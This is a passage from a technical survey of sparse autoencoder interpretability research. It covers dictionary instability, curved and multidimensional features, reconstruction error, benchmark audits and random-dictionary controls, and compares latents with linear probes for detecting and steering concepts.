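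The sparsity penalty also favours dictionaries that combine features. To represent ten colours and ten shapes separately, a dictionary needs 20 latents, two of which are active for a red triangle. With 100 latents, it can have one for every combination, so only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty even if the model handles colour and shape independently.

### Different dictionaries from the same layer

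If latents were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should contain the same latents as a smaller one, plus any that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Shi and colleagues first moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same layer. They reported that adding all the latents that were unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four of its 2,304 latents for each direction and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. In earlier work with this technique, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

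The latents are often not basic units, but the smaller parts they split into may not be either. Leask and colleagues trained the second autoencoder only on the dictionary's directions and did not test whether the model uses the parts separately. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is much higher than random directions would have, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

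In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 runs to estimate the chance that a latent from one run would have a similar latent in another. The stable latents, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden vector and predict the next token. The unstable ones had weak effects individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

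The individual directions of the unstable latents changed between runs, but together the latents spanned much the same subspace each time, so they were not simply noise. A plane, for example, has many possible pairs of axes, so two runs can recover the same plane with different axes. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data, where dictionaries found the correct subspace but not the individual directions.

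The unstable directions effectively filled 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The unstable space is still large, so knowing that a latent lies in it gives little information about what the latent means. An explanation of a single latent is safer to rely on if a similar latent appears in several runs.

Some apparent remedies for instability have been disappointing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that archetypal dictionaries had no stability advantage when runs started from independent directions. The design had seemed highly stable because every run had started from the same directions.

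### Features with more than one dimension

Each latent has a single direction, but some features may need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines such a feature as one that no choice of axes can separate into simpler parts. Under this definition, latitude and longitude are two features if they vary independently. Dog breeds are also separate features if each breed has its own direction and only one is present at a time.

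Days of the week are a better candidate. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the days form a circle in calendar order, as do the vectors for the months. A day's position on the circle requires two coordinates, which depend on each other. The circle lies in a plane, so a linear readout can recover both coordinates, and the feature is still linear in that sense.

A sparse autoencoder tends to represent such a circle with many latents, each covering a small stretch. Suppose a point lies on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two perpendicular dictionary directions. Representing it with those two latents takes a strength of 0.71 each, for a total penalty of 1.41. A single latent aligned with the point takes a strength of 1, for a penalty of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours adding directions around the circle over using two that span its plane.

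To find the whole feature, Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity and plotted the part of the hidden vector that each group reconstructed, which revealed the circles. They then tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on calendar arithmetic, such as adding a number of days to a weekday. Replacing only the part of the hidden vector in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The circle therefore carries most of the relevant information, although this does not prove that the model computes with it as a circle. Correlated features with one direction each can also produce circles.

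A sparse dictionary can also split shapes other than circles. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a model that tracks a character count along a curve in a low-dimensional space. The model manipulates the curve as a whole, but a dictionary divides it into separate latents for different ranges of the count. Someone who examined one of these latents would find a detector for certain numbers and could miss that the model has a single continuous counter.

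Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who tested five dictionary designs on curved features in Llama-3.1-8B. Using more latents kept improving the reconstruction of each curve well beyond the number needed to span the space containing it, so the dictionaries were covering each curve with many overlapping latents instead of a few that spanned its space. For calendar years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

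Statistics on which latents were active together separated the groups for colours, days and temperatures, but similarity between the latents' directions did not. Checking when latents are active, as well as comparing their directions, can therefore help a researcher tell whether they belong to one curve.

### Letting latents interact

An ordinary decoder can only add latents together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that it therefore cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee, unless it has a separate latent for the company. Their decoder also multiplies latents:

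ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ.

The first sum is the ordinary one. The second adds a direction for each pair of latents that are active together, and the third adds one for each group of three. The encoder stays the same, so each latent still responds to a single direction.

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead compresses the latents into a small shared space, typically with 64 dimensions, and multiplies them there. In GPT-2 small, this added only about 3% more parameters. Across four language models, probes trained on the latents had F1 scores about 8% higher on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two latents occurred together (r = 0.06), so the extra terms capture more than co-occurrence.

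The drawback is that a latent's contribution to the reconstruction now depends on which other latents are active, so its dictionary direction only partly describes that contribution.

It is also unclear how much interactions between latents are needed, even when including them improves reconstruction. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a module that combines the autoencoder's latents. Reconstruction error fell by 41%. The module has a linear part and a part that multiplies latents. When the reconstructions replaced the model's hidden vectors, the linear part alone reduced the resulting distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. Claflin suggests that a much larger ordinary autoencoder could learn some of the same combinations.

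### What the code leaves out

Even the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the hidden vectors unexplained. If this error were random noise, researchers could ignore it. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues tested whether the error was random by trying to predict it from the original hidden vector with a linear regression.

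Shi and colleagues report that the regression predicted the error's coordinates with an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary. It predicted the squared size of the error even better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore structured, and some contexts are consistently hard to represent.

Part of the reconstruction error probably consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, but the rest stayed about the same size. Another part may come from dense features, which are active on nearly every input. A latent for such a feature would incur the sparsity penalty nearly all the time, so training may reach a lower loss by leaving it out. The autoencoder may also introduce errors itself. Separating these sources depends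 on assumptions that are hard to check, and even the predictable part of the error may not be interpretable.

In Gao and colleagues' fits, the error approached a constant above zero as the number of latents grew, which is another sign that some of it will be hard to remove. They suggested that hidden vectors might contain a component without sparse structure. Consistent with this, adding latents barely improved the reconstruction of artificial noise. But the constant is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they trained, and a different method might get below it.

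A reconstruction can be close to the original vector and still leave out information that affects the model's output. Claflin found that an ordinary autoencoder's error shifted the model's next-token predictions about three times as much as a random error of the same size. Gurnee had earlier found ratios between 2 and 4.5.

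## Testing whether the recovered features are the model's own

Accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary lists the model's own features. Judging a dictionary requires a precise claim, a test that the claim could fail, and a control dictionary that should do badly on the same test. The control matters because dictionaries with partly random directions score surprisingly well on several standard tests.

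### Six claims about a feature

The six levels on which Shi and colleagues rank claims about features each need their own kind of evidence.

| Level | Claim | Test that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present | Some decoder predicts the feature from the hidden vector better than a guess made without the vector | A probe beats that guess on new texts |
| 2. Readable | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance | The decoder's R² on new texts |
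| 3. Correctly identified | The dictionary contains the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and length | Comparison with known directions |
| 4. Able to replace the original | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector | The change in the model's loss or predictions |
| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing, adding or swapping the feature |
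| 6. Predictive of new behaviour | The explanation predicts effects that nobody used in building it | Predictions written down before a new experiment |

A claim at one level does not imply the claims at lower levels. In the earlier sport example, the absorbing code would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (level 4), even though its direction for football is wrong (level 3).

A latent can also have the right direction for a feature but fail to activate when the feature is present, which makes it useless for testing whether the model uses that feature. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which 22 features each matched a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of the 22 latents stayed at zero whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary up to 17 did. Switching off such a latent would have no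 effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature.

For level 4, researchers often report the "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with removing the hidden vector altogether:

loss recovered = (loss after removal − loss with reconstruction) / (loss after removal − original loss).

The percentage of loss recovered depends on what replaces the hidden vector when it is removed. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the dictionary's reconstruction, 10 with zeros in place of the hidden vector, and 5 with the vector's average value. The same dictionary then recovers 96% of the loss relative to zeros and 85% relative to the average. Published studies use both baselines, so their percentages are often not comparable.

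### Chess and Othello

In language models trained on board games, some of the features a dictionary should recover are known in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models were given only lists of moves, but linear probes can read the contents of the board from their hidden vectors almost perfectly. A good dictionary should therefore have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

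The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they took each combination of piece and square (768 in chess), found the latent that best detected it, and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they collected, for each combination, every latent whose activation correctly indicated it at least 95% of the time. On new games, they predicted that the piece was on that square whenever any of those latents was active.

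Feature splitting lowers coverage but not board reconstruction. Suppose five latents each respond to a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. The best single latent misses four fifths of the cases, so its F1 score is only 0.33, but the five together detect the knight perfectly.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
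|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dictionary, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best dictionary, transformer with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries therefore contain most of the information about the board, but rarely have one latent per fact. They also score lower than probes on both measures. The low scores for randomly weighted transformers show that these tests mostly measure something the trained models have learned.

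These tests can still mislead without further controls. Shi and colleagues point out that the board reconstruction score in chess was 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Pieces often stand on their starting squares, so a latent can predict them correctly without information about the game. When Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. A low score can also reflect a weakness in the model rather than the dictionary. The dictionaries did worst on strategic concepts that linear probes also recovered poorly.

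Karvonen and colleagues also found that doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved both board scores, but the usual measures of sparsity and preserved behaviour stayed about the same and so did not reflect the improvement.

### Artificial data

Karvonen and colleagues knew which facts the hidden vectors should contain, but not which directions represent them. To test whether a dictionary finds the right directions, researchers need data they built from known directions.

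Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and made hidden vectors with an average of 20 active features. They trained four kinds of dictionary on these vectors, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

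When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, so that measure could not distinguish them. But TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is crowded, since the compressed-sensing formula from earlier gives about 100, the full width of the layer, compared with less than a quarter of the width in the Gemma-sized example. But crowding alone can't explain the failures, because TopK recovered nearly everything from the same data when features were equally common. TopK lost that advantage on real hidden vectors, where it behaved much like the other designs.

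*SynthSAEBench* is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features occur only with others, as football occurs only with sport. The dictionaries have 4,096 latents, so they cannot cover every feature. Because every feature is a direction by construction, a design that fails here is very unlikely to work on a language model, though success here does not guarantee that it will.

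The benchmark also supports a suspicion that Bricken and colleagues had when they chose a single-pass encoder over a search. Dictionaries trained with matching pursuit, a search that picks directions one at a time, reconstructed the vectors well by exploiting the overlap between the true directions, without learning the directions themselves.

### SAEBench and its rankings

For ordinary language models, where nobody has an answer key, the standard test suite is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Its developers trained more than 200 dictionaries on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries cover seven designs, three widths and six levels of sparsity, and all had the same training procedure. The suite has eight groups of scores, including reconstruction, absorption and these five:

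- **Sparse probing**: how well a probe limited to one or a few latents detects a named concept.
- **Automated interpretability**: how well a language model predicts from a latent's description when the latent is active.
- **Spurious correlation removal**: researchers train a probe for profession on data in which, say, every doctor is male, so that it partly detects gender. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
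- **Targeted probe perturbation**: researchers switch off the latents that matter most to the probe for one class, and compare the damage to that probe with the damage to the probes for other classes.
- **RAVEL**: the editing test mentioned earlier, here applied to latents.

Which dictionaries rank best depends on the measure. According to Shi and colleagues, Matryoshka dictionaries with 65,000 latents led on five of the eight measures, although they were only average at reconstructing vectors for a given sparsity. Widening a dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. The developers chose not to combine the scores into one because any choice of weights would hide such trade-offs.

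### An audit of the benchmark

Some of the disagreement comes from the scores themselves. Chanin, who helped develop SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The first check was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds, so any variation between runs is noise. If s is the standard deviation across the runs, two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

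| Score | Average of five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

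A low-noise score can still fail to separate similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed in one setting, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best for each seed. If a researcher had trained each version once and picked the best, the choice would have depended mostly on the random seed.

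The audit also checked whether scores improve as a dictionary trains. With 500 latents switched off, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse during training. With the standard 10 latents switched off, spurious correlation removal scores still got worse for two of four dictionaries.

The strongest evidence against spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation comes from artificial data. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect partial dictionary, which contained 4,096 of the true directions and always returned their exact strengths. On spurious correlation removal at the standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, scores tended to be higher for dictionaries whose directions matched the true ones less closely (a rank correlation of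 −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting had essentially no correlation with the quality of the directions.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features that the dictionaries were wide enough to cover. But its scores saturate with 16 latents, where nearly every trained dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

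Chanin recommends dropping two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which weakens any ranking that relied on them. Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which Chanin's audit did not cover, and on RAVEL, which had little noise. But a test with little noise may still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL and automated interpretability both need real language, so Chanin could not check them against known features. The best available check on their scores is a control.

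### Dictionaries with random parts

A test can randomise either the transformer or the dictionary. For a chess transformer, randomising the weights reduced the dictionary's scores to almost zero. But in SAEBench, targeted probe perturbation gave a higher score to a dictionary trained on a random transformer. SAEBench's developers caution that the random model's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

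Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the dictionary in three ways:

- **Frozen directions**: the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains as usual.
- **Near-random directions**: the dictionary directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder**: the directions used to compute the latents keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the dictionary directions train as usual.

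These controls scored close to fully trained dictionaries on three standard tests. A control scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL. If these tests measured whether a dictionary had learned the model's features, the controls should have scored far lower.

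RAVEL is the most demanding of the three because it tests edits. Researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the dictionary, then train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They turn the edited latents back into a hidden vector and let the model continue. If the mask is for countries, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing therefore scores 0.5, and so does an edit that changes every fact.

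The close pairs come from different controls, and no single control kept up with the trained dictionary everywhere. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
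| Near-random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen directions did well on probing but scored only 0.05 higher on RAVEL than an edit that does nothing. The near-random directions matched the trained dictionary on RAVEL but not on probing. Across all designs, layers and models, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. At the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, all RAVEL scores, including the trained dictionaries', were close to 0.5, so only the RAVEL results at layer 12 are informative.

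### What the controls could still learn

Each of the three controls is only partly random. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. In the control with frozen directions, training can adjust all of the encoder's roughly 170 million weights. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these two scores, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. On single-latent probing, where guessing scores 0.5, its advantage over guessing was more than a third smaller than the trained dictionary's.

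It still did well enough to be a reason for caution, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Random directions in BERT produced a similar illusion, but this one partly persisted under a stricter test in which half of the texts did not activate the latent.

The "near-random" constraint also leaves latents room to align partly with features. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction, so each latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. This is too low for a good match, but far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. It may be enough for edits that combine many latents, such as those RAVEL's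 mask can make.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which cuts that component to 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the single-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So the extra freedom probably doesn't fully explain the scores, and a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions. The researchers present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

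### Controlling a known circuit

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) introduced a test on which random directions do badly. It uses a task that GPT-2 small can do, and other researchers had already traced how the model does it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three facts about the sentence determine what happens inside the model: who receives the book, who gives it, and which name comes first.

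To change one of these facts, the researchers took the activations from a second prompt that differed only in that fact. Copying them into the model's run on the first prompt shows what a perfect edit would do. They then tried to get the same effect by removing and adding only a few latents, chosen to bring the vector as close as possible to the one from the second prompt. The limit makes the test hard, because changing enough latents would rebuild the second vector whatever the latents' directions were. The test doesn't require the latents to have a meaning people can recognise.

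Dictionaries built by hand served as a reference. The direction for "Mary receives" is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. Replacing one direction with another gave the same answer as the perfect edit over 80% of the time, which shows that a sparse, interpretable code exists for the task. Sparse autoencoders trained on such prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed more changes than the handmade dictionaries.

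When Makelov and colleagues froze the dictionary directions at random values, the dictionaries performed far worse on the task than ordinary task-trained ones, so learned directions matter on this test, unlike on some of the others. But dictionaries trained on general web text, which is how researchers normally train them, did no better than the frozen ones and often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. The researchers had not tuned their dictionaries thoroughly, and designs have improved since 2024, so newer dictionaries might pass. The result covers one task in one small model.

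### Variance and behaviour

Training optimizes a dictionary to explain variance, but the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that affect the output. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 that no later layer uses, and another with a variance of 1 that determines the next word. A reconstruction with only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses the information that determines the next word.

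*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case. According to Shi and colleagues, an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents to represent the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other texts had almost no effect on the output, except at the first token. A latent in this group could have a clear description and help with reconstruction, yet be irrelevant to what the model does.

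Braun and colleagues proposed training the dictionary so that the model's predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector. Their version used two latents for that direction. It also preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents, which were just as interpretable. However, preserved behaviour is no longer an independent test of the dictionary, because the dictionary was trained to preserve it.

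Shi and colleagues also describe a report by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that directly measured the gap between variance and effect. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in a layer that would, on average, most raise the chance of the model producing that token now or later in the text. They then obtained vectors for various concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and approximated each vector as closely as they could using 16 of these directions. These approximations accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's vector.

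One experiment tested what the small component does by asking the model to name members of a category and swapping parts of one concept's vector for the corresponding parts of another's.

| What they swapped | How often the new concept reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The small component | 59% |
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
| The remaining 93% or so of the variance | 5% |

In this task, a dictionary could explain over 90% of the vector's variance and still miss the part that matters most. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the output, so a large effect is partly expected. It is more surprising that the rest of the vector had almost no effect. That remainder may still matter for things the task does not test, such as grammar, and the calculation of the directions ignores nonlinear effects. The company's models are private, and Shi and colleagues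 found no replication. The experiment also did not test whether sparse autoencoders lose the small component.

### What a credible report should include

Someone who claims that a dictionary has recovered a model's features should report:

1. The level of the claim, and the score of a linear probe for the same concept where one is available.
2. The dictionary's width, L0 and share of dead latents, along with the loss recovered and what "removal" meant in calculating it.
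3. Results from several training runs and several runs of each test, with the spread. A difference smaller than the spread says nothing about which dictionary is better.
4. The same scores for dictionaries with frozen directions, near-random directions and a frozen encoder, all trained on the same data with the same settings. Korznikov and colleagues advise comparing each score separately instead of giving an overall pass or fail.
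5. The same scores for a dictionary trained on a copy of the transformer with random weights, and a check that the labels can't be guessed from surface details such as a piece's starting square.
6. For any causal claim, how many latents the edit changed, what else it affected, and what happened when an edit of the same size used random directions or the part of the vector that the dictionary leaves out.
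7. For any claim to explain the model's computation, at least one prediction about new inputs or edits that the researchers wrote down before testing it.

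## Detecting and changing concepts with the recovered features

A latent can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's own features, as long as it detects or changes a concept better than a simpler method would. So far, latents have rarely outperformed simpler methods when researchers can name the concept and collect examples of it. Ordinary probes detect such concepts more reliably, and prompts usually steer the model better. Latents are more promising for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

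### Detecting a named concept

There was good reason to expect latents to help with detection. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, one per residual stream dimension, so with few examples it can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, so it should be less likely to do this if each latent stands for a real concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with probes trained on raw hidden vectors. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For the latent probes, they took Gemma-2-9B's hidden vector at the last token of each text and encoded it with Gemma Scope dictionaries. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive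 and negative examples. For the raw vectors, they trained logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. They measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The researchers tested whether adding latent probes to a set of other probes would improve scores on new texts. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, because trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test score would have exaggerated how well the latents work. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

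The researchers then made the tasks harder. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from zero to half. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any condition. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression on the raw vector beat the latent probes in every condition.

It also did better when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent does not activate on the French phrase at all. The researchers also had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped those that seemed irrelevant. On two tasks this raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the change in texts had lowered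 it. So the main problem was that even the relevant latents were too narrow.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for latents when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and the latents' share fell to 8.7% once the researchers let those probes learn which tokens to use. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than the team's preliminary ones.

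Better dictionaries have not improved detection much. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, but it was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a sparse coding method whose directions vary less between training runs. The method did about as well as the best sparse autoencoders on the same 113 tasks, so more stable directions alone did not improve detection.

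Results from other kinds of data are similar. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicts the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passes the validation tests for that error. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier on image categories and 0.897 for the best combination of latents, although only the classifier had full use of the labels.

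### Why latents fall behind

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents do worse partly because a reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe can't use all the information in a vector. In the earlier example of one neuron that stores French minus football, no linear probe can detect "either French or football", since the value is +1 for one and −1 for the other. With two latents, one for each sign, a linear probe can easily detect it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether latents help.

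In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections than the training data and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

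A linear probe on the hidden vectors was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, contrary to the team's expectation. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed vectors also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the dictionary had lost some information relevant to harmful intent.

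Linear probes can also fail on new combinations of concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy case with three concepts, at most two of which occur together. The training data includes two of the three possible pairs, and the test uses the third. A sparse autoencoder also failed, even with full supervision, while a search for the sparsest code recovered all three concepts. So a probe trained on French texts and legal texts, but not on French legal texts, may need testing on the combination.

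### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden vectors. The comparison covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one already had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary Gemma responses as negative examples. The test set also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

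| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a standard finetuning method | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, rank-one finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

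The difference of means is the average hidden vector on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. It needs no training beyond this calculation, yet no other method detected concepts better.

Latents did badly at detection mainly because their descriptions were unreliable. Using the labelled examples to choose a different latent closed 90% of the gap to the difference of means. However, counting words did almost as well as these latents, so the test texts were probably easy to classify.

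For steering, the researchers added a multiple of each method's direction to the hidden vectors while Gemma answered an ordinary instruction. A language model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

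and it is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the best, and reported the score on five other instructions. Prompting had no strength to tune. A language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and Gemma received it before the instruction.

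The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. This fits the earlier example, in which the best direction for detecting French was a poor one for adding it. ReFT-r1 avoids the problem by learning a single direction that must both detect the concept and make the example texts more likely when added to the hidden vectors.

The difference of means scored higher than latents on average, but it beat them on only 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Prompting beat latents on about 95% of concepts. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

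### Choosing better latents for steering

Templeton and colleagues had steered Claude 3 Sonnet using latents that no one had specified in advance, so AxBench's low scores could reflect a poor choice of latents. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the automatic descriptions of latents tend to name single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

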